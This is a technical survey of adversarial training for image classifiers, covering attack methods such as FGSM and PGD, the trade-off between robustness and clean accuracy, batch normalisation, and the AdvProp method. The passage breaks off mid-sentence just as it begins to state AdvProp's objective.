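# Training on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs

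## Background: attacked inputs, clean accuracy and batch normalisation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An altered photograph usually looks the same as the original to a person. Adversarial training means training a model on these attacked inputs with their correct labels. It is usually used as a defence because it makes the model harder to fool, but it also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Some studies have found that it can instead improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the best-known case, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) raised the accuracy of image classifiers on ordinary photographs with AdvProp, a method that gives attacked images their own normalisation layers. It is much less clear when to expect such a gain and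 what produces it.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier put an image in a chosen wrong class. They made AlexNet, an early image classifier, label a series of photographs "ostrich" with average changes of under one per cent of the pixel range. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right after they added random noise as large as the whole pixel range, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

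An unaltered input is called clean, natural or, in work on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), "benign". Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as on the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise small colour photographs. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

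A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. A regulariser is anything that narrows this gap, usually while making the fit to the training data slightly worse. Two common ones are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Much of the argument that training on attacked inputs improves accuracy depends on the idea that they also act as a regulariser.

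Transfer learning uses what a model learned on one task (the source) to do better on another (the target). Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, distinguish two ways of doing it. Fixed-feature transfer keeps the pretrained network as it is and trains only a new final layer on its outputs. Full-network transfer takes the pretrained weights as a starting point and retrains them all. (The literature also says that adversarial examples "transfer" when an attack built for one model fools another, which is a separate matter.)

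### How to make an attacked input

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction of each adjustment. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

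$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every number in the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value goes up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget.

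Such small steps do so much damage because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

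Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. $\Pi$ is a projection that moves the image back to the nearest permitted point if a step has carried it outside the permitted region around $x$. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside that region, and for their colour photographs they took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. PGD is the stronger attack, but it takes more computation because every step needs another pass through the network. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018, hereafter *Feature Denoising*)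 used 30 steps and puts the total computation at roughly 30 times that of ordinary training.

Some attackers instead target a particular wrong class, taking steps that reduce the loss for that class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network with FGSM and found that it became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They concluded that a one-step perturbation computed from the true label is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it, an effect they called label leaking. To avoid this, they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

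### Three training objectives

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean data small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs and their labels. Pure adversarial training replaces each input with the worst version of it that the budget allows, where $\delta$ is the perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

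This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. In practice the inner maximum is out of reach, so the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the result, and repeats. Clean images never enter the loss. Mixed adversarial training keeps them in:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[w\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-w)\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

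The weight $w$ sets the relative influence of clean and attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues set it to one half, used FGSM to approximate the maximum, and reported that this first guess worked well enough that they did not explore others. Xie, Tan and colleagues added the two losses, which also weights them equally. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of every 32 images with attacked versions and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one.

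Two other methods are called "adversarial" but don't use attacked inputs in this sense. In domain-adversarial training, a network learns features that hide which domain the data came from, such as which person produced a recording, while a second classifier tries to identify the domain. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a network that produces artificial images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. Xie and Yuille (2019) point out in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that people who train GANs sometimes keep real and generated images in separate batches, much as AdvProp separates clean and attacked ones.

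### What ε measures

The budget has no common unit. Most image studies limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm) and count in steps of the usual 8-bit scale, which runs from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues drew budgets at random up to 16, and Xie, Tan and colleagues mostly used budgets between 1 and 4. MNIST studies tend to use a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on that scale, which is about 64 steps out of 255. A change that large would badly distort a photograph but leaves a digit legible, since MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white.

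Salman and colleagues instead limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 3 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image allows each value to move by about two steps out of 255. The same limit also lets the attacker change just nine values from one end of the range to the other. An L∞ limit of 3 steps rules that out but allows a larger total change, with an L2 norm of up to about 4.6.

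For EEG, Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, set the budget as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation, because a sensible perturbation size depends on how strong the signal is. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 is therefore a twentieth of a standard deviation. These figures can be compared directly with another study's only if the norm, the scale and any preprocessing match.

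### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a type of layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. A network processes its training data in small groups, or mini-batches. Take one activation, meaning one number computed inside the network, and let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be its values for the $m$ examples in a mini-batch. The layer computes

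$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta$$

and passes $y_i$ on. The small constant $c$ keeps the division stable. (Ioffe and Szegedy write it as $\varepsilon$, but it has nothing to do with the attack budget.)

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are the normalisation statistics, which the layer computes from the data passing through it. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are the affine parameters, which the network learns by gradient descent along with its other weights. They let the layer undo the normalisation where that helps, since setting $\gamma = \sigma$ and $\beta = \mu$ restores the original values. A network with two sets of batch normalisation layers has two copies of both the statistics and the affine parameters, so a gain from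 the second set could come from the separate statistics or from the separate affine parameters.

During training, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current mini-batch, so its output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. At test time, a prediction should depend only on its own input, so the layer uses a fixed mean and variance averaged over many training batches, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ keep their learned values.

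Batch normalisation works as intended if the examples in a batch come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that half are attacked, and that some activation has mean 2 and variance 1 on clean images but mean 4 and variance 3 on attacked ones. The mixed batch has mean 3 and variance 3, so the average clean activation is normalised to about −0.58 instead of 0. Averages of these mixed statistics are also used at test time, when all the images may be clean. The affine parameters can correct the offset for either group, but not for both at once. AdvProp is based on the hypothesis that this kind of mismatch is a main reason why training on attacked images reduces clean accuracy.

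### Early gains and later losses

In one of the first reports, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that had an error rate of 1.6% with weight decay and about 1.3% with dropout. Adding a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples to the training data, without dropout, reduced the error to below 1.2%. The gain appeared only when they attacked the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the image.

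Goodfellow and colleagues did improve accuracy by attacking the image alone. Their error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000 digits. A larger network had an error of 1.14% and overfitted slightly without attacked inputs, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with them. This difference is more convincing, though they had also changed the rule for when to stop training. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) also found better accuracy on the original MNIST test images.

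Results on larger datasets were the opposite. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains about 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

| Study | Data | Training inputs | ε (L∞) | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | mixed, FGSM | 0.25 on a 0–1 scale | 99.06% → 99.16% |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | attacked only, PGD | 0.3 on a 0–1 scale | 99.2% → 98.8% |
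| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | mixed, one-step | up to 16 of 255 | 78.4% → 77.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | attacked only, PGD | 8 of 255 | 95.2% → 87.3% |
| *Feature Denoising* | ImageNet | attacked only, PGD | 16 of 255 | 78.91% → 62.32% |

Xie, Tan and colleagues say that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 on ImageNet; the losses in the table are 7.9 and 16.6 points. They say that earlier gains were limited to small datasets such as MNIST, or to training that also used unlabelled images.

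Dataset size cannot fully explain the loss of clean accuracy, because Mądry and colleagues also lost a little on MNIST. The losses in the two ImageNet rows also differ by a factor of twenty, even though the photographs are the same. The two rows used different networks, numbers of attack steps and shares of clean images, so the table cannot show which of these caused the larger loss.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that attacked inputs act as a regulariser, which helps a model that overfits. ImageNet models of the time still made many mistakes on their own training images, so a regulariser could raise their training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, came closer to isolating the effect of the amount of data by training on subsets of different sizes. With few examples,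 adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. As they added data, the improvement shrank and adversarial training eventually reduced clean accuracy. On the full datasets, it did so even when they put clean examples back into the batches.

The same conflict has appeared more recently in EEG research. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) says that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on benign samples. It reports that applying Euclidean alignment before adversarial training improves both clean and robust accuracy. Euclidean alignment makes recordings from different people or sessions statistically more alike.

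## Theory: when training on attacked inputs should help or hurt accuracy

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst possible attack. The classifier computes $w^\top x + b$ and predicts the label +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example is $y(w^\top x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. An attacker who may change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every value against the sign of its weight. Input $i$ then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and all the inputs together lower it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

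$$\zeta\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\right), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1+e^z).$$

With $w = (3, 0.5)$, $b = 0$, $x = (1, 2)$ and a true label of +1, the clean margin is $3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-4})$, about 0.018. The L1 norm of the weights is 3.5, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the margin by 0.35. It changes the input to $(0.9, 1.9)$, which gives a margin of 3.65 and a loss of about 0.026.

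Training against this attack favours small weights, as does an ordinary L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss. The L1 penalty is the same however well the model is doing, but the attack adds less loss, and so puts less pressure on the weights, as the model becomes confident in the correct answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the L1 penalty would add 0.35 for these weights on every example. The attack adds less than 0.008 to the loss on the example above, about 0.19 for an example exactly on the decision boundary, and close to 0.35 only for examples that the model gets badly wrong.

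The penalty from adversarial training doesn't fade for a model that underfits, because such a model makes few confident predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes underfitting worse, which agrees with the suggestion by Kurakin and colleagues that attacked inputs help mainly when a model overfits. Goodfellow and colleagues also saw the difference between the adversarial and L1 penalties in a neural network on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

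Later work extends this view to other simple models. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) finds that adversarial training sometimes gives nearly the same solutions as methods that shrink the parameters, but lets one set $\varepsilon$ without knowing how noisy the data are. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the linear results to kernel methods, which can fit curved functions. For deep networks, the formula is only an analogy.

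### Weak features and the trade-off

The linear formula also shows which features adversarial training keeps. A weight $w_i$ raises the average margin by $w_i$ times the average of $y x_i$, and the attack lowers it by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. A feature is therefore worth using only if its average agreement with the label is larger than about $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues found this threshold when they trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a cut-off set by $\varepsilon$.

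In a small training set, some of those weak correlations arise by chance, so ignoring them reduces overfitting. In a large training set, most of the remaining weak correlations are real, so ignoring them loses information. This would explain why Tsipras and colleagues saw adversarial training help accuracy on small training sets and hurt it on large ones. Their own explanation is that the attacks act as useful data augmentation when there is too little data to learn a good ordinary classifier.

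They then constructed a distribution in which the conflict is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, for example 0.95. The other $d$ features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Each of these features is nearly useless for predicting the label, but their average is very informative. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak feature to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

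Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this distribution any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an L∞ attack with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$. If $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% on both. Adversarial training of a linear classifier finds that second solution, which lowers clean accuracy from over 99% to 95%.

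The theorem applies to every classifier, including deep networks, and assumes unlimited data, so neither a larger model nor more examples would remove the conflict for data that resembled this distribution. The main objection is that real images do not resemble it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in the toy problem does not produce proper adversarial examples, because it makes the weak features look as they would in an example of the opposite class and so can change the most likely label. An imperceptible change to a photograph does not change its correct label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) adds that nearly identical images from different classes are too rare to turn up in the usual test sets, and concludes that the trade-off on image benchmarks is not intrinsic. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this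 objection. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may owe some of their accuracy to brittle features, and would lose it when trained not to use them.

Their measurements on full training sets do show the effect of the budget that the threshold would predict:

| Data | ε (L∞) | Ordinary training | Mixed adversarial training | Pure adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
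| MNIST | 0.1 on a 0–1 scale | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
| MNIST | 0.3 on a 0–1 scale | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |

The gain on MNIST at the smaller budget is about a dozen test digits. On CIFAR-10, both budgets reduced clean accuracy, the larger one much more.

### Would a more flexible model avoid the loss?

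Another explanation, which Nakkiran proposed in 2019, is that an accurate and robust classifier may exist but be too complex for the kind of model in use. The strongest recent result in this direction is in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), which compares adversarial training with the Bayes classifier, the classifier with the lowest possible error on the distribution. If the classifier can take any shape, adversarial training produces a decision boundary within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes boundary when the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it has corners. The proof builds on earlier work showing that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty that, for small $\varepsilon$, approximates the length of the boundary.

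The result assumes two classes and smoothly varying data, with one class clearly becoming more likely than the other as a point crosses the boundary. It also requires unlimited data or a huge sample, of the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ for $d$ inputs and a constant $C$ between 1.5 and 3. With only ten inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples, and an MNIST digit has 784 inputs. The theorem therefore shows that a small budget need not reduce accuracy much in principle, but it doesn't show how a real network will perform on a real dataset.

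With unlimited data and a completely flexible model, ordinary training already finds the most accurate classifier, so training on attacked inputs could at best match its accuracy. It can improve accuracy only when the data or the model is limited, or when training is imperfect.

### How correct extra data can hurt

Lack of capacity looks like a poor explanation for the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that an adversarially trained network classified all of its training images correctly, both clean and attacked, but generalised worse, losing nearly eight points of clean test accuracy.

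They reproduced this in a small problem in which the best predictor is also robust. The inputs are nearly always whole numbers, with an occasional value slightly to either side. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise, so the true function looks like a staircase and a small shift in the input never changes the right answer. With 40 examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is almost always close. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around each training point, and the resulting staircase is wrong where there are no examples. With 25,000 examples, every whole number is in the training set, and adversarial training beats ordinary training because it also gets the rare in-between inputs right.

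When the true function was flat, adversarial training gave better accuracy than standard training at every sample size, because forcing the predictor to be flat made it less sensitive to noise. In this problem, attacked inputs regularise the model if the robust function is simple, but the model needs more data before they help if that function is complicated.

Raghunathan and colleagues found both patterns in neural networks. On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy most when there were few training examples, and the gain faded as they added more. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adding more examples eventually turned the gain into a loss, and Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the different result to a different initialisation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, but by less as the training set grew. They expected the gap to close with enough data,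 but this extrapolates beyond the size of the dataset.

A year later, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, worked out the linear case exactly. They assume noiseless labels $y = x^\top\theta^*$ and more parameters than examples, so many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly. The learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

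Suppose the true parameters are $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$. The learner's smallest-norm estimate is $(0, 0, 1)$, which is wrong only in the first parameter. Adding the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct label, 1, forces the first two parameters to sum to 1. The smallest-norm solution splits that total equally, so the estimate becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. This halves the error in the first parameter but introduces an error of 0.5 in the second.

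Whether this helps depends on the test data. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squared values of the first two inputs, and assume the inputs are uncorrelated. The expected squared error changes from $\lambda_1$ to $0.25\lambda_1 + 0.25\lambda_2$. If both are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the extra label was correct.

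The general theorem has the same structure. Write $v$ for the part of $\theta^*$ that the extra data newly reveal, $w$ for the part that remains unknown, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the inputs (with mean zero). The extra data reduce the clean error by

$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and large enough to outweigh it, as in the example. Extra data cannot hurt if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, or if the combined data cover every direction in the input space. So the risk is greatest when a model has many more parameters than its data can determine. The regularisation view implies nearly the opposite, that a large model with little data is the most likely to gain. The two views agree only if the robust function is simple enough that the learner's inductive bias leads to it.

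Unlabelled data can help recover the lost accuracy. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a new model on clean and attacked versions of both sets. The ordinary model's predictions keep the new model from going wrong on inputs outside the labelled set. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in the linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, the new model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

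On CIFAR-10, robust self-training recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the 95.2% of ordinary training. Self-training on the same unlabelled images without attacks reached 96.4%. At small budgets, robust self-training beat ordinary training at every sample size, but the unlabelled images may account for that gain.

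### More data can make things worse

In the staircase problem, enough data eventually removes the harm to accuracy. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether this holds in general. In their main model, each feature of an example is normally distributed around $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the label, and a linear classifier with bounded weights minimises a linear loss under an L∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is well below $\mu$, more data always reduces the loss on clean inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is just below $\mu$, that loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added. If $\varepsilon$ is above $\mu$, it eventually rises with every added example.

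The case of a single feature explains the rise for large $\varepsilon$. Let $u$ be the average of $yx$ in the training sample. Adversarial training picks the weight $w$ that maximises $wu - \varepsilon|w|$, so it uses the feature if $u$ is above $\varepsilon$ and sets the weight to zero if $u$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. In a small sample $u$ sometimes exceeds $\varepsilon$ by chance, but as the sample grows $u$ converges to $\mu$, which is below $\varepsilon$, so training reliably discards a useful feature.

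The evidence for the middle regime is weaker. The proof by Min and colleagues uses a formula that gives the weight the wrong sign when $u$ is between 0 and $\varepsilon$, where a weight of zero has a lower attacked loss. If the weight is set to zero there, more data always helps when $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu$, and the temporary rise disappears. They saw a similar rise and fall in a separate simulation that counted classification errors, for budgets between 0.7 and 1 with $\mu = 1$. They did not test deep networks, but in a two-feature support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, the test loss rose with more data at $\varepsilon = 0.7$.

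This result need not conflict with the hope that more data will close the gap on CIFAR-10, because the two concern different attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues noted in 2020 that the strong attacks of Min and colleagues are large enough to change the correct answer. More data should help if $\varepsilon$ stays below the useful signal, but otherwise it will not stop adversarial training from hurting accuracy. Whether a photograph's useful signals are larger than an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255 or 8/255 has to be measured, and the answer probably differs from feature to feature.

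### Why robust features might transfer

A model can lose accuracy on its own task and still learn features that are useful for other tasks. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this happens. The paper assumes $T$ source tasks with $n$ examples each. Every input is a $p$-dimensional vector of noise plus a signal that depends on the label, and the signals for all tasks lie in a shared subspace of only $r$ dimensions. The learner finds the best direction for each source task, combines these directions to estimate the subspace, and then fits a small classifier within it for the target task. This is fixed-feature transfer with a two-layer linear network.

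Without further structure, attacks bring essentially no benefit, because ordinary training already estimates the subspace about as well as any method can. Deng and colleagues found two kinds of structure that change this:

- Some source tasks have much stronger signals than others. An L2 attack with a budget between the weak and the strong signals wipes out the weak tasks, so the learner estimates the subspace from the strong ones. The bound on the error in the subspace shrinks in proportion to the strength of the strong signals.
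- Only about $s$ of the $p$ input values carry any signal. An L∞ attack removes most of the others, and a term in the error bound that grew with $\sqrt{p}$ now grows with $s$.

The new bound also contains a factor of $\log(T+p)$, which reduces the second gain. With 10,000 inputs of which ten matter, $\sqrt{p}/s$ is 10 and the logarithm is at least 9, so the net gain is small until $p$ is much larger. Both results also require a suitable $\varepsilon$. Still, the theory allows for a model to transfer better after becoming worse at its source tasks. Deng and colleagues also measured gains in real networks, for instance from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on a tenth of ImageNet.

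These conditions suggest that the benefit comes from discarding unhelpful inputs and tasks, which other regularisers might also do. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) argues this, treating adversarial training as one regulariser among several. It proves that stronger regularisation of the feature extractor gives a better bound on transfer relative to source-task performance. In its experiments, more robust models sometimes transferred worse.

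Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a newer form of transfer, in which a pretrained model learns a task from a few labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. The model is a simplified transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with linear attention layers. With enough layers and adversarial pretraining on many tasks, it approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks from clean examples alone. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this even with unlimited data.

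However, training on attacked inputs may lower clean accuracy. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the signal and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise. The most accurate clean classifier weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the most robust one by $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the budget. Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.3)$ and the two noise variances are 1 and 0.01. The second feature is small but very reliable, and the clean classifier is right 99.9% of the time. With $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to an L2 budget of about 0.58, the robust classifier gives that feature much less weight, and its clean accuracy is about 88%. If the variances were equal, the two classifiers would be the same and clean accuracy would not drop. Unlike Deng and colleagues, Kumano describes the limit of unlimited data, where there is no overfitting for the attacks to prevent.

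### Towards deep networks

There is still little theory for deeper, nonlinear networks, and most of it concerns robust accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer for images and again finds three regimes. As the budget grows relative to the signal, training first behaves much as it does on clean data, then the attention layers reduce to a nearly linear model, and then learning fails. In the favourable range, the network can fit its training data perfectly and still have a small robust test error. The analysis gives no condition under which clean accuracy improves.

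Two other studies look for the mechanism in trained models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop features that an attack can easily flip, as the threshold in the linear case would suggest. It hypothesises that this happens because each flipped feature adds to the loss and interferes with the features that the model keeps. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points to memorisation instead. Attacks make the hardest training examples much harder, and late in training the network starts to memorise them while its test accuracy falls. Both effects grow with the attack budget. Something similar happens in the staircase problem, where the learner distorts its function to fit the surroundings of a few training points.

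## ImageNet experiments: separate batch normalisation for attacked images

The theory allows attacked inputs to improve clean accuracy, but it can't be used to predict whether they will for a deep network trained on more than a million photographs. The best-known evidence that they can is the AdvProp paper by Xie and colleagues. Most of its experiments use EfficientNets, a family of image networks of increasing size. The smallest, B0, has 5.3 million parameters and takes images 224 pixels wide, while B7 has 66 million and takes images 600 pixels wide.

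### Attacked images first, clean images afterwards

Xie and colleagues began with a pilot that needed no change to the network. They trained B3 and B7 on attacked images alone for 175 epochs (passes through the training set), then on clean images for the remaining epochs. The attack was PGD with an L∞ budget of 4 out of 255, in five steps of size 1.

B3 reached 81.7% with ordinary training and 78.2% with attacked images alone. Fine-tuning on clean images then raised the latter to 81.5%, 0.2 points below ordinary training. For B7, the same procedure reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above the 84.5% from ordinary training.

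These differences are small. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, put the variation between repeated ImageNet runs at about 0.1 points, and Xie and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. Xie and colleagues still concluded from the pilot that a large network can learn something from attacked images that helps it on clean ones. They also concluded that pure adversarial training lowers clean accuracy mainly because clean and attacked images come from different distributions, so what a network learns from one does not transfer well to the other.

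The pilot supports the first conclusion better than the second. Fine-tuning on clean images would probably restore clean accuracy whatever had lowered it, so the recovery is weak evidence about the cause. The later clean training may also overwrite part of what the network learned from the attacks. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for a way to train on both kinds of image at once.

### The mismatch hypothesis in numbers

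Mixed adversarial training uses clean and attacked images together, but in earlier ImageNet studies it had reduced accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues attributed the drop to batch normalisation, arguing that the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither kind of image.

Suppose an activation has mean 0 on clean images and mean 1 on attacked ones, with variance 1 in both groups. A batch that is half clean and half attacked has mean 0.5. Its variance is 1.25, the sum of the average variance within the groups (1) and the variance between their means (0.25). A shared batch normalisation layer subtracts 0.5 and divides by $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$. Clean activations then have mean −0.45 and attacked ones have mean +0.45, both with variance 0.8. With a separate layer for each group, both would have mean 0 and variance 1.

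The size of the error depends on how far the attack moves the activations. If the two means differ by $d$, the mixture has variance $1 + d^2/4$ and the clean activations end up off centre by

$$\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{1+d^2/4}}.$$

For $d = 0.2$, the variance is 1.01 and the offset is about 0.1, so a weak attack should do little harm. This fits Xie and colleagues' argument that smaller budgets reduce the mismatch.

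The example also shows that wrong statistics do not destroy information, and that the affine parameters can correct them for one of the two groups. Any harm must therefore come from using the same later weights for both groups, or from the effect on training. The arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible, but only experiments can show whether the statistics are what matters. Later studies have tested this directly.

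### The algorithm

AdvProp gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers, an arrangement that Xie and Yuille had already used in 2019. All other layers, including the convolutions that hold most of the weights, are common to both kinds of image. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Attack these images, computing the gradients through the auxiliary layers.
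3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main layers and compute its loss.
4. Pass the attacked batch through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute its loss against the true labels.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the sum.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the network classifies every test image through the main ones. In symbols, let $\theta$ be the shared weights, and let $\phi_c$ and $\phi_a$ be the affine parameters of the main and auxiliary layers. The objective is

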